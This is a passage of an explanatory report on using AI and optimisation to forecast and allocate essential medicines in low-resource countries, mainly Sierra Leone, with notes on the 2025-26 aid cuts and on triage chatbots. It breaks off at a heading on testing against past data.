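# AI for medicine access in low-resource regions: forecasting, delivery and triage chatbots

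## How medicines and care reach patients where doctors are few

In many low- and middle-income countries, the government runs the medicine supply chain, foreign donors pay for much of the medicine, and the person who treats the patient often has no medical degree. Health ministries, charities and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast how much of a medicine each clinic will need, divide the stock, plan deliveries, answer patients who write in with symptoms, and advise health workers during consultations.

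The aim in each case is better access, which means that patients get the right medicine in time. This is a stricter standard than availability, which only requires the medicine to be on the clinic's shelf. *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Chung, 2024) cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that nearly 2 billion people lack access to essential medicines.

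### One medicine, from purchase to patient

Since 2010, the government of Sierra Leone has offered pregnant women and children under five free care and free medicines, including the common antibiotic amoxicillin. It provides these through more than a thousand public facilities in 16 districts.

Someone first has to buy or donate the drug. Donors such as UNICEF provide 70 to 80 percent of Sierra Leone's essential medicines in a typical quarter, but the amounts vary widely. Bastani and colleagues report an average amoxicillin supply over 2022 and 2023 of about 2.9 million units, with a standard deviation (roughly, the usual distance from the average) of 2.4 million. Supply at a sixth of the average, or nearly twice the average, would therefore not be unusual. Orders are also slow to arrive, taking from six weeks to six months or more for goods that the United States bought, according to *USAID's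 Role in Global Health Supply Chain Programs* (Nepomnyashchiy, Baker and Chovitz, 2025). Planners therefore need a national forecast well before the medicines are needed, and no later step can make up for an order that was much too small.

The amoxicillin then goes to a central store. All nine of Sierra Leone's central warehouses are in the capital, Freetown, where staff count the stock by hand and type the totals into a computer. Boxes with different expiry dates and pack sizes are stored together, which makes it hard to send out the oldest first, and some stock expires before anyone uses it.

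The next step is allocation, which means deciding how many units each place receives. Until 2023 the National Medical Supplies Agency did this with an elaborate Excel file (it has since moved to a machine-learning system). Each quarter, facilities requested an amount based on their average use over the previous three months. The agency typically set aside 70 percent of the stock for the district medical stores, which supply the smaller clinics, and split the rest between two groups of hospitals. A district store with a tenth of the stores' share therefore got 7 percent of the national stock (0.7 × 0.1). Collecting the requests was slow, so the agency sometimes used the previous quarter's instead. Even requests that arrived on time were flawed, because average use over three dry months is a poor guide to what a clinic needs in the rainy season, when malaria increases.

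Delivery is also slow because the agency has too few trucks to serve every district at once. A full round takes almost a month, and longer in the flood season. If the president is due to visit a district, the agency schedules that district's delivery around the visit. After each delivery, district staff take the medicine to the clinics.

Because deliveries come only once a quarter, a clinic that runs out in the fifth week may wait two months for more, while another clinic nearby has boxes it will never use. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by agency officials that about 42 percent of facilities' requests went unfilled. Shortages occurred even when the country had enough stock overall. In Tonkolili district in early 2022, 22 percent of the facilities with stock had more than they needed, while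 10 percent of those that had run out earlier were still short. Better allocation could fix this kind of mismatch without buying more medicine, but software cannot solve a true national shortage.

Suppose that in one month the children who come to a clinic need 100 courses of amoxicillin and the clinic has 60. Demand is the amount patients need from the clinic, whether or not they get it, so here it is 100 courses. Consumption is the amount the clinic hands out, which is 60. Unmet demand is the difference, 40. The clinic has a stockout, a period with none of that medicine left, from when it hands out the last course until the next delivery.

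The clinic's monthly report will include the 60 but not the 40, because nobody records the patients who left with nothing. Statisticians call this demand censoring, and it can mislead anyone who forecasts from such reports. Many reports also never arrive. About 40 percent of the monthly consumption figures for Sierra Leone's facilities are missing.

When a public facility is out of a drug, staff usually write a prescription slip and tell the family to look for the drug at a private seller, according to Nepomnyashchiy and colleagues. Some families pay the higher price and others go without. Even when medicines are in stock, patients can't get them if the facility is closed. On a field visit, Chung and colleagues found a small health post closed for two days running, and residents said they often went to larger, more reliable facilities instead.

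### One patient, from first symptom to hospital

A two-year-old with a fever, in a village several hours from a hospital, may first see a community health worker, a local person with short training who gives basic care and refers patients onward. The next stop is a health post or a health centre. *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* (Tantum, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels above those in Zambia as the mini hospital, which can run diagnostic tests, do minor surgery and keep patients overnight, and the first-level hospital, which takes referrals from the levels below it.

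At the health centre the child may well see a clinical officer rather than a doctor, because doctors are scarce. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and diagnose and treat patients, often with no senior colleague to ask. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 3 doctors per 10,000 people, against an average of 39 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tantum and colleagues cite one doctor per 12,000 people in Zambia. Nurses and other staff are scarce as well. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, where WHO recommends four.

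At every stage of the child's journey, someone has to do triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. The mother decides whether the fever can wait until morning, the community health worker chooses between treatment at home and a long trip to the health centre, and the clinical officer decides whether to send the child to hospital. An unnecessary trip takes a day of the family's time and adds to the queue, but the child may die if someone underestimates the urgency.

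Reaching a health worker does not guarantee adequate care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had reached the health system. They interpret this as a problem with the quality of care, which seems right. Poor quality can mean a wrong diagnosis. It can presumably also mean that a child is diagnosed correctly at a clinic that has run out of amoxicillin, in which case the problem is also one of medicine supply.

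AI enters a patient's care at two points. A triage chatbot, usually used before any visit, takes the patient's description of their symptoms and gives advice or rates how urgent the case is. Decision support software advises the health worker during the visit, but the health worker makes the decision.

### What the software does

People call very different programs "AI". One kind, a forecasting model, uses past figures to estimate a future one but does not allocate supplies. It might use a clinic's consumption over the last three years, the month and the type of facility to estimate that the clinic will need about 100 courses of amoxicillin next quarter, and probably between 80 and 120.

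An optimisation program makes or proposes that choice. People give it a goal, such as the least possible unmet demand across all clinics, and a set of limits, such as the number of boxes in the central store. The program searches for the best plan within those limits. The same mathematics can plan a truck's route by minimising distance, with the size of the truck as a limit. If the forecast is wrong, the plan may be a poor one even when the program works correctly.

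A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. It can respond to a worried parent's message, or read a clinical officer's notes and suggest a diagnosis the officer missed. It can also give wrong answers that sound certain. Agweyu and colleagues point out that the training text comes largely from rich countries' health systems, so a model may be wrong about which diseases are common in a rural district and which treatments a clinic there can offer.

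Only the LLMs are new. Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, dates from the 1940s, and the random forest, the forecasting method now used in Sierra Leone, is about 25 years old. Much of the software in daily use is not AI. The old Excel file calculated a three-month average. Most US-supported countries plan their orders with the Quantification Analytics Tool, which is planning software that people type data into. A health official choosing a product will learn more by asking what goes into it, what it produces and who acts on the results than by asking whether it is AI.

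### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States used to pay for a large share of this chain. According to Nepomnyashchiy and colleagues, its aid agency, USAID, committed $1.15 billion to ten supply projects in fiscal year 2024. About 86 percent of that went to one project, GHSC-PSM, which the contractor Chemonics runs and which mostly buys and delivers HIV and malaria products. In nine countries the US money equaled more than a tenth of the government's own health spending, and in Haiti it equaled 37 percent.

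In January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid and ordered projects to stop work. In March it announced that it was ending 83 percent of USAID's programmes, and in July the agency stopped administering aid and the State Department took over the remaining programmes. According to US Government Accountability Office figures cited in *Old threats anew*, a November 2026 review, the government had terminated about 6,780 of 7,510 USAID awards by March 2026, and the agency's staff had fallen from 13,600 to 241 by April. Other donors also cut aid, and net aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.3 percent in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record.

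GHSC-PSM's own *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is the most detailed account of how much of this reached clinics. The project reported that 69 percent of malaria deliveries arrived on time and in full between July and September 2025, against a target of 80 percent. HIV deliveries stayed above the target, but the project reported 44 stockout risks for HIV products across 20 countries in the same months. The most common causes included delays from the US aid review, funding gaps, late orders and deliveries funded by the countries' own governments, and product expiry. The project also projected stockouts of malaria tests in ten countries and had shipments planned for six of them.

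These figures deserve some care because they come from a contractor describing its own work. The report's count of 28 consecutive quarters of meeting the on-time delivery target leaves out January to March 2025, the quarter of the stop-work order, when the project did not track the measure. A national stockout risk is a warning of a possible shortage and does not show how many clinics ran out of stock.

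*The impact of suspensions and reductions in health official development assistance* (WHO, 2025) surveyed staff in 108 WHO country offices in March and early April 2025. Over a third of offices reported shortages of medicines and other health products for major diseases. Community health workers ranked first among the affected occupations. WHO warns that it did not check the answers against other data.

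In Zambia, Tantum and colleagues visited 34 facilities in April and May 2025, and staff at 24 of them attributed changes to the USAID cuts. At six of those 24, staff reported a drop in essential medicines. One nurse described giving patients three months of HIV drugs per visit instead of six because the hospital expected a shortage. At some rural facilities, volunteers who had lost their US-funded payments stopped their outreach work. But the researchers had no figures from before the cuts, and nearly half of the 330 workers they interviewed reported no change to the health system. *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia*, a 2025 modelling study, describes more severe disruption to HIV care. It reports that the courier network that carried patients' samples to laboratories, four-fifths of it US-funded, collapsed and that severe local stockouts followed.

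These findings are good evidence of disruption, but they don't reliably show how large it was. Early surveys may also have understated it. Nepomnyashchiy and colleagues point out that the supply chain is so long that a missed order leads to an empty shelf only months later, when it is too late to prevent the shortage.

The uncertainty continued into 2026. In March the State Department extended the Chemonics contract to 2027, but weeks later it announced plans to end it by 30 May without a clear handover plan, according to the HIV advocacy group AVAC (2026). Sources quoted in The Star's *US upends global supply program for malaria and HIV* (2026) called the new timetable unrealistic because ordering for hard-to-reach places can take up to a year. KFF's *The America First Global Health Strategy and Pooled Procurement* notes that the State Department had never bought health products on a large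 scale before. By October, Partners In Health's *The Destructive Consequences of Dismantling Global Supply Chains* described countries that had to build their own purchasing and delivery systems in a hurry. The group campaigns against the cuts but also runs clinics that depend on these supplies.

For anyone hoping to use AI here, the damage to data may matter as much as the missing supplies, because forecasting models need health facilities' records. US-funded staff often led the yearly forecasts and entered the data. US money also paid for software licences, servers, mobile data and supervisors' visits to check that a clinic's reported stock matched its shelves. Of the 65 WHO offices that answered a question about data systems, 45 percent reported disruption to systems for routine health statistics and 32 percent to systems for tracking supplies. A records clerk at a rural hospital in Zambia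 told Tantum and colleagues that the facility's USAID-funded internet link had stopped working and that keeping records had become hard. Smart reports in *State Department lays out a new global health arrangement in Rio* that, at a conference in July 2026, US officials presented plans for national health information systems under government control, and that governments welcomed the greater control but asked where the money and staff to sustain services would come from.

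## Forecasting what each clinic will need

### The records

Clinics in Sierra Leone report their stock through DHIS2 (District Health Information Software 2), a database that 53 of Africa's 54 countries use. Each month, a clinic enters how much of each medicine it had at the start, handed out and had left at the end, and whether it ran out. The country moved from paper to electronic reporting in 2019, so the usable figures begin in January 2020. A second system, mSupply, covers the warehouses. It holds expiry dates, invoices for what each facility received, and stock counts from before each quarterly allocation.

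In 2018, Project Last Mile, a USAID-funded programme inspired by Coca-Cola's supply chain, began building a more detailed system to digitise the supply data, so that the agency could restock clinics more often and more precisely. By 2023 its systems had reached only 15 government hospitals and 103 other facilities, about 8 percent of the total. Chung and colleagues attributed this limited reach to logistical problems. The remaining facilities still had only the monthly DHIS2 figures.

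For the mid-2023 allocation, those figures ran from January 2020 to January 2023. Each medicine at each clinic therefore had at most 37 monthly observations, covering only three rainy seasons, so it is hard to tell a seasonal rise from chance. Most clinics have fewer than 37, and how many are missing depends heavily on the product. In the quarters before the new system started, hardly any figures were missing for oral rehydration salts or zinc tablets. In the eleven districts that kept the old method at first, about 91 percent were missing for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and all were missing for the steroid prednisolone.

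Cleaning removes more. The first check is whether the stock adds up:

closing balance = opening balance + received − dispensed + adjustments or losses

Chung and colleagues discard any month in which a clinic's stock figures don't add up. A clinic that starts the month with 50 units, receives 100 and hands out 90 should have 60 left. If it reports 80 and records no adjustment, at least one number is wrong and nobody can tell which. The researchers also discard rows in which every quantity is zero, since these are probably default values that nobody changed, and they cut the highest and lowest 5 percent of values as likely typing errors.

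These rules are reasonable, but they can discard real information. An all-zero row can be a true report from a clinic that had nothing and received nothing. The top 5 percent presumably includes some real outbreaks as well as typing errors.

*Deploying machine learning with messy, real world data* (Finnegan, Potenziani and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier ten-week pilot in eastern Uganda that used machine learning to sort health facilities into similar groups. The team spent six of the ten weeks collecting, cleaning and linking data. It then dropped every DHIS2 variable because it could not fill the gaps with any confidence.

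### How a stockout distorts the forecast

Suppose a clinic's patients need 100 units of a medicine every month. The clinic hands out 100 in each of the first two months, but in the third it runs out after handing out 40. The old Excel file in Sierra Leone used a three-month average, as many health programmes still do. In this case, the average is (100 + 100 + 40) / 3 = 80.

If the agency now sends 80 units a month for the next quarter, or 240 in all, the clinic will again hand out 100, 100 and 40, and the average will again be 80. The forecast is a fifth too low, and nothing in the procedure will correct it. It will even look exactly right to an official who checks it against the reported consumption. If the agency can send only 216 units, the clinic will hand out 100, 100 and 16, and the next forecast will fall to 72.

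This problem is called demand censoring. The usual remedy is to drop every month with a stockout from the figures the model is trained to predict, as Chung and colleagues do. In the example, that leaves two months of 100, so the forecast is 100.

The dropped months are not a random sample, because clinics are most likely to run out when demand is high. Suppose the third month fell in the rainy season and patients actually needed 140 units. The records would look the same (100, 100, 40), and dropping the last month would still give an estimate of 100, which is too low for the next rainy month. Clinics that run out every quarter also lose more of their records than clinics that never do, so a model trained on the remaining records mostly reflects the well-supplied clinics.

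Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means the cases used to train a model differ from those it later has to handle. It also makes a model look better than it is, because the test months exclude stockouts too. Chung and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add population data partly because of it. Another option is censored regression, which keeps the 40 but treats it as "at least 40". This wastes less data, but the forecaster has to make an assumption about how demand behaves above the observed level.

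### Which method to use

A rolling average needs three numbers, and a pharmacist can check it by hand. But a stockout lowers the next forecast even if demand has not fallen, and the average lags behind seasonal changes in demand.

Planners can also forecast without consumption records. A forecast from disease counts multiplies the expected number of cases by the medicine each case requires, so 50 children with pneumonia at one course each need 50 courses of amoxicillin. A forecast from population multiplies the number of people a clinic serves by a typical rate of use. The advantage of both methods is that running out of stock doesn't directly lower the estimate, although patients may stay away from a clinic they know has run out, which lowers its case count. But both methods estimate how much medicine people need, which can differ greatly from how much they will come and ask for. Both also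 require accurate counts. In Ethiopia, R4D, a non-profit that studied supply and financing in four African countries, found outdated population figures, poor consumption records and few facilities that documented their forecasts. Officials higher up often adjusted the facilities' requests to match past spending.

Ethiopia is now trying a system called forlab+, which combines data on consumption with data on patient visits, treatments and laboratory tests. Mulatu (2025), in *Ethiopian Health Facilities Adopt Pharmaceuticals Demand Forecasting Platform*, reports that more than 5,000 public facilities adopted it in less than a year. These adoption figures don't show whether the forecasts improved.

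Classical time-series methods fit a formula to the past values of one series, such as the record for one medicine at one clinic, and extend it forward. Exponential smoothing gives recent months more weight than old ones and can add a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA predicts each value from the previous values and the previous errors. Both methods are well understood and need little computation, and when records are long and regular, it is hard to forecast more accurately with other methods. Chung and colleagues judged that 37 observations, many of them missing, were too few for these methods.

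They chose a random forest instead, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a record, such as whether the month is July or whether the clinic used more than 80 units last month. The answers lead to a group of similar past records, and the tree's forecast is the average of that group. A forest can learn a rule like "demand rises in July, but only for malaria drugs and mostly in the countryside" without anyone writing it down. Its weakness here is that it can never forecast a value above the highest in its training data, because every forecast is an average of those values.

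The questions can only concern information that someone has supplied, which practitioners call features. In Sierra Leone these are:

- the clinic's own past: recent consumption, its average over the last one to six months, how much it varied over three and six months, and how many records exist
- the product, and its average consumption across all clinics over the last one to six months and the last ten
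- the clinic's identity, type, district and coordinates
- the month and the year

The list does not include rainfall or disease reports. The month can indicate when the rainy season usually comes, but the forecast would reflect an early one only after clinics had reported higher consumption.

Neural networks can represent even more complicated patterns, but they usually need more data and more expert tuning. Chung and colleagues compared their forest with a neural network, LASSO (a form of linear regression that discards unhelpful features), the three-month average, and a separate probability curve for each clinic and product. They measured the mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives large misses more weight. On data not used for training, the forest had the lowest error for all the medicines that the agency had picked as representative.

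The program that divides the stock also needs a measure of how uncertain each forecast is. The forest supplies the expected demand, and the spread comes from the clinic's own history with that product. If a clinic has an expected demand of 100 units with a standard deviation of 15, and demand follows the usual bell curve, it will need more than about 125 units only one time in twenty.

Chung and colleagues forecast only one quarter ahead because they found longer forecasts too noisy to be useful. Orders can take six months or more to arrive, so a one-quarter forecast helps officials divide stock already in the warehouse but comes too late to help them decide how much to buy.

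### One model for all clinics

Thirty-seven observations are not much data for training a model. Multi-task learning addresses this by training a single model on many related problems at once. Here, each combination of clinic and product is one problem.

If forecasters treat each clinic separately, the best constant forecast for clinic *n* is its own average, μₙ, and other clinics' records don't affect it. If they pool the records, the forecast is μ(xₜₙ), where xₜₙ is the list of features for clinic *n* in month *t* and μ is a single function fitted to all the clinics' records. Chung and colleagues trained one model for medicines and one for supplies such as syringes and gloves. The medicines model uses records of 38 products at more than a thousand facilities. The new system doesn't allocate 13 of those products, including amoxicillin, but their records are still informative.

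Suppose a rural clinic has eight usable months of data on a malaria drug, none of them from the rainy season. Its own records don't show a seasonal rise in demand, but if those of dozens of similar clinics do, the shared model can apply that pattern to this clinic.

That only works if the clinic is similar, and clinics with poor records tend to be different. They are often in poorer districts and short of staff, which is why their records are poor. A model trained mostly on clinics with good records could consistently overestimate or underestimate what these clinics need, and they would then get the wrong amount of medicine quarter after quarter.

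Catalytic priors are meant to guard against this. The idea is to make up some artificial records from a simpler model and mix them into the real ones. In Sierra Leone the simpler model is a population estimate:

expected demand = C × r × p

Here *p* is the number of people a clinic serves, *r* is the share of them who are women or children, and *C* is the average demand for the medicine per eligible person. Nobody had a list of *p*, so Chung and colleagues estimated it. They used satellite images of vegetation as a sign of where people are active, and a map of travel times to assign each place to the clinic people could reach fastest. They then added up published population counts for 100-metre squares. The value of *r* comes from the 2015 census.

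They created one artificial record for each clinic in each period and adjusted the weight of these records relative to the real ones. In a made-up example, two clinics each have a population estimate of 100 units a month and real records that average 60. The first has 36 usable months of real records and the second has 3. Each also has 36 artificial records, which count a quarter as much as real ones and so together weigh as much as 9 real months. The first clinic's forecast is then (36 × 60 + 9 × 100) / 45 = 68, and the second's is (3 × 60 + 9 × 100) / 12 = 90. A random forest does not combine records this neatly, but its forecast also gets closer to the population estimate when a clinic has fewer real records.

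Chung and colleagues describe the population estimate as noisier but less biased, because missing reports and stockouts at a particular clinic don't affect it. That seems right for differences between clinics but is less clear for the overall level. *C* comes from the same national records, so a shortage across the whole country could make the estimate too low everywhere. The method also assumes that people use the nearest clinic, although some bypass it for a larger one. The team's published tests don't separate the prior's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

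### How the methods compare elsewhere

The fullest comparison of forecasting methods concerns contraceptives in Côte d'Ivoire. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods using monthly records of 11 products at 156 sites from 2016 to 2019. The forecasts covered one to three months ahead from three different starting points.

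Their main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecast's average miss by the average miss, over the training years, from repeating the figure for the same month a year earlier. They also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the accuracy of the whole forecast range. A narrow range lowers the CRPS, while an actual value far from the centre of the range raises it. Lower is better on both measures.

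| Method | Mean MASE | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.743 | 9.997 |
| Hybrid of machine learning and a planner's estimate | 0.775 | 9.868 |
| LightGBM (decision trees built in sequence) | 0.833 | 10.131 |
| TimeGPT, pretrained, with extra features | 1.258 | 15.635 |
| Linear regression, one model for all sites | 1.269 | 12.611 |
| Chronos, pretrained | 1.305 | 15.018 |
| Three-month moving average | 1.373 | 15.701 |
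| ARIMA | 1.386 | 15.703 |
| Same month last year | 1.603 | 17.511 |
| Demographic formula | 16.072 | none |

The random forest's average error was a little over half that of the three-month average, the method the sites used. One run of the forest took more than five hours on an ordinary processor, compared with about five minutes for the three-month average, but this hardly matters for a forecast made once a month or once a quarter.

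The forest presumably did better partly because it was a single model that shared data across all sites, while ARIMA and the moving average treated each series alone. But the linear regression was also a single model for all sites with the same features, and it did only slightly better than the moving average on MASE, so the forest's ability to represent irregular patterns seems to matter as well.

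The hybrid is meant to use what local planners know. It takes the range that several machine-learning models produce together and shifts it towards a planner's single forecast. This cut the MASE of the combined models from 0.847 to 0.775. However, Hewage and colleagues had no real planners' forecasts, so they used the demographic formula instead. The formula was by far the worst method in the table, so it is odd that mixing it in helped at all. A second version of the hybrid, which shifted the range all the way to the formula's number, had a MASE of 4.36. The hybrid needs a test with real planners' forecasts before anyone relies on this result.

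A bigger limitation of the whole comparison is that Hewage and colleagues removed every series with a stockout or a missing value, which reduced the number from 1,454 to 1,360. The table therefore shows how the methods perform when consumption roughly equals demand, but not how they perform when stockouts censor demand, which is most of the difficulty in a country like Sierra Leone.

The data came from a 2020 USAID forecasting competition, whose winning entry had a MASE of 0.990. Hewage and colleagues' newer figures look much better, but they are only roughly comparable because they come from several test periods, while the competition used one fixed period. In *Application of random forest model to predict the demand of essential medicines*, Mbonyinshuti, Nkurunziza and colleagues (2022) applied a random forest to 17 medicines for chronic diseases in Rwanda.

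The pretrained models, TimeGPT and Chronos, learn from billions of data points in fields such as retail, energy and web traffic, and a user can then apply them to a new series without further training. That would be very convenient for a ministry with no data scientists. In Côte d'Ivoire they did slightly better than the moving average and much worse than the forest, but these were early versions that mostly handled one series at a time. A successor model can handle several related series together. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that this model's short-term forecasts of respiratory infections were competitive with a European benchmark that combines many specialists' models. The result is encouraging for medicine demand but doesn't settle much, because European infection counts are much tidier than stock records from a rural clinic.

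*The prediction of essential medicine demand using machine learning and traditional methods* (Biadigilign, Tagele and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the ten most-used medicines at 47 facilities around Gondar, Ethiopia. It compared them by R², the share of the variation in consumption that the forecasts account for, where 1 would be perfect. XGBoost, another method that builds decision trees in sequence, reached 0.87 on the test data, compared with 0.62 for ARIMA and 0.48 for a naive forecast.

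These numbers are weak evidence of how well the models would predict future consumption. The researchers had only five yearly figures per medicine and facility, because monthly records were often missing, and they split the data at random rather than by date. A model could therefore use a clinic's consumption in 2020 and 2022 to estimate 2021, which is much easier than predicting the next year. The study also included only facilities with five years of complete data, which left 31 of the area's 182 health centres.

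The results also don't show that XGBoost is more accurate than the methods closest to it. Its typical error is listed as 0.18, compared with 0.46 for ordinary gradient boosting, but both have an R² of 0.87. On the same test data and the same scale, equal R² would mean equal error, so the two error figures are probably on different scales. The random forest's error, listed as 75, is certainly on a different scale. Biadigilign and colleagues do show that several machine-learning methods described the differences between facilities and medicines better than the traditional methods did.

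### Where simple methods hold up

A simple average would have improved on Ethiopia's national forecasts. In a doctoral dissertation, *Configuring Forecasting Techniques and Supply Chain Strategies to Enhance Resilience*, Bilal (2025) compared the official forecasts for 33 products with what the national supply service later issued. The average error was below 50 percent for only 13 of them. Most of the forecasts were less accurate than a naive benchmark of the kind that repeats an earlier figure. Bilal also tried three simple alternatives, and a three-year moving average did best for most products.

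In a follow-up study, *The missing puzzle piece*, Bilal, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues (2025) asked experts at the supply service what drives the monthly figures for 33 essential medicines. The answers included restocking cycles, the yearly stock count and seasonal outbreaks. The first two have nothing to do with patients. For example, a warehouse presumably issues less medicine in the month it counts its stock, and a model without information about the count would treat the dip as a fall in demand. Adding these factors improved the forecasts significantly, and the classical time-series models gained the most. Bilal and colleagues recommend using simple, transparent methods that the service can keep running, and routinely collecting information about such factors.

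This contradicts the results from Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire less than it may seem to, because Ethiopia's series describe a medicine's distribution nationally, and totals over many clinics are smoother than the figures for any one of them. Hewage and colleagues also found that trends and seasons that were clear at national level disappeared in the noise at single sites. A ministry can therefore probably forecast national needs well with a simple method and a calendar of known events, but it has more to gain from a shared model if it wants a figure for each of a thousand clinics. Even then, a more elaborate method isn't automatically an improvement, since the plain three-month average did marginally better than ARIMA in Côte d'Ivoire.

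### Outbreaks and donor shortfalls

All of these methods forecast from past data, which doesn't capture some of what determines a clinic's needs. An outbreak raises demand at once, but the forecast doesn't reflect it until clinics have reported a month of higher consumption and the agency has retrained the model, which happens once a quarter in Sierra Leone. The cleaning rules will then delete any outbreak months in which clinics ran out, and may remove the remaining months as outliers if their figures fall in the top 5 percent. Even if those figures were kept, a random forest couldn't forecast above the highest value in its training data.

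Supply can also fail for reasons unrelated to patients. In the last quarter of 2023, a few months after Sierra Leone extended the new system nationwide, the government made no allocation because donors had sent too little medicine. Widespread stockouts in such a quarter also make later forecasts worse, because they leave fewer usable months of data to train on. The aid cuts of 2025 will presumably have the same effect on a larger scale.

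Local staff often know about such things before they show up in the data. USAID officials told Hewage and colleagues that planners at the sites often adjust forecasts to make up for faulty data. For example, a stockout may have distorted the figures, or the planners may know that a product is about to go out of use. But much of what they know is not written down. Bilal suggests that supply services record events that affect consumption alongside the consumption itself. This costs little and, unlike a better algorithm, would also help the next person who has to forecast by hand.

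The other defence is to plan for the range of likely demand instead of only the expected figure. According to the same USAID officials, decision-makers care most about the upper end of a forecast, because they want to avoid running out. For the clinic with an expected demand of 100, that might mean sending 125. This is sensible when the warehouse is full, but otherwise the extra 25 units have to come from another clinic's share.

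## Dividing scarce stock among clinics

Once the forecasts are ready, someone has to decide how many units each clinic receives. In Sierra Leone an optimisation program now proposes these amounts, for each medicine separately and for one quarter at a time. Its goal is the smallest possible unmet demand, added up over all clinics. Because demand is uncertain, the program minimises the expected total, which is the average over the levels of demand that the forecasts allow:

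E[ Σₙ max(Dₙ − sₙ − aₙ, 0) ], subject to Σₙ aₙ ≤ b and aₙ ≥ 0

Here Dₙ is the demand at clinic *n*, sₙ is the stock already on its shelf, aₙ is the amount the program sends, and *b* is the stock in the central warehouses. The "max" sets unmet demand to zero when the clinic has more stock than it needs, so a surplus in one place doesn't cancel out a shortage in another.

The program draws many possible sets of demands from the forecasts and finds the allocation with the lowest average unmet demand across them. Suppose three draws for a clinic with no stock are 80, 100 and 120 units. Sending 100 units leaves 0, 0 and 20 unmet, an average of about 7. Sending 120 leaves nothing unmet, but the extra 20 units have to come from clinics that may need them more. The problem consists of sums and inequalities, so it is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly for a thousand clinics.

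Chung and colleagues point out that almost any plan for dividing stock works when there is plenty, and no plan helps much when there is hardly any. In their data, the central stock was often about equal to the clinics' total need. A good plan can help most in that situation, because every box sent to the wrong clinic leaves another clinic short.

### An equal share of the shortfall

If all the forecasts are equally uncertain, the best plan follows a simple rule:

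allocation = expected need − (total expected need − central stock) / number of clinics

A clinic's expected need is its expected demand minus the stock on its shelf. Suppose three clinics have expected needs of 100, 60 and 20 units, and the warehouse has 150. The total need is 180, so the shortfall is 30. Splitting it equally gives each clinic 10 units less than its expected need, so the clinics get 90, 50 and 10. If the forecasts are right, 30 units of demand go unmet.

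The shares are equal because one more unit only helps a clinic that would otherwise run short. The expected benefit of that unit is therefore the probability that the clinic runs short. Moving a unit from a clinic with a lower probability to one with a higher probability reduces the expected unmet demand, so the planner can keep moving units until the probabilities are equal. If the forecasts are equally uncertain, this happens when every clinic's stock is the same number of units below its expected need.

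Some forecasts are more uncertain than others, and the program in Sierra Leone uses a separate standard deviation for each clinic and product. By the same reasoning, each clinic's cut is proportional to its standard deviation. If three clinics have standard deviations of 15, 10 and 5 units, they lose 15, 10 and 5 units. The clinics with the least predictable demand therefore lose the most when stock is short.

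The rule can also leave small clinics with a much smaller fraction of what they need. In the first example, the equal cut takes a tenth of the large clinic's need but half of the small clinic's. A clinic whose need is smaller than its share of the shortfall gets nothing, and the others split the stock. Cutting every clinic by the same proportion would give 83, 50 and 17 units and, if the forecasts were exactly right, would leave the same 30 unmet. Minimising unmet demand treats every missing unit the same, regardless of who goes without it. A ministry that wants every village to have at least some stock can set a minimum for each clinic, though this leaves somewhat more demand unmet overall.

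A bad forecast can do as much harm as the shortage itself. Suppose the model forecasts 60 units for each of the three clinics. The national total of 180 is still correct, but every clinic now gets 50 units. The large clinic is 50 short, the middle one is 10 short, and the small one has 30 more than it needs. Unmet demand has doubled to 60, although the warehouse held the same 150 units.

Minimising the number of clinics that run out can concentrate the shortage without getting patients any more medicine. If the forecasts are right, sending 70, 60 and 20 units leaves one clinic short instead of three, but 30 units of demand are still unmet, all at the largest clinic. Once demand is uncertain, this plan is worse than sharing the shortage equally. If demand at each clinic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, the expected unmet demand is about 38 units, compared with about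 32.5 for equal shares. Chung and colleagues note that, taken to its extreme, minimising stockouts means sending nothing to a few of the busiest facilities so that all the others stay full.

### Training the forecast for the decision

Forecasting models are normally trained to minimize average error, which gives an error at one clinic the same weight as an equal error at another. For allocation, however, some errors matter far more than others. A clinic with 200 units in stock needs no delivery whether its patients will need 60 units or 90, so a forecast that is off by 30 does no harm. At a clinic about to run out, the same error can leave 30 units of demand unmet.

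Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, set out this mismatch between what the model learns and what the planner needs. Their remedy is decision-aware learning, which trains the forecasting model with the later decision in view. In the version that Sierra Leone adopted, this means extra weight on the clinics that are likely to run short:

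1. Train an ordinary model in which every record counts the same.
2. Run the allocation program on that model's forecasts.
3. Mark each record where the allocation would have been less than the clinic turned out to need.
4. Train the model again, with the marked records counting for more.

The second round of training minimises

Σ (m + c) × (forecast − actual)²

where *m* is 1 for a marked record and 0 for any other, and *c* is a constant that keeps the unmarked records in play. If *c* were 1, a marked record would count twice as much as an unmarked one.

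The weights are based on how unmet demand changes when one clinic's forecast rises by a unit. That clinic's allocation rises by slightly less than a unit, and every other clinic loses a little. The exchange reduces expected unmet demand if this clinic is more likely to run short than the average clinic. Chung and colleagues simplify that probability to yes or no, and they use squared errors because these are faster to compute than the absolute errors in their derivation. The method is therefore an approximation, and only a test can show whether it helps. It is practical because it works with any model that accepts weighted records, including the random forest they already had.

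### The test on past data

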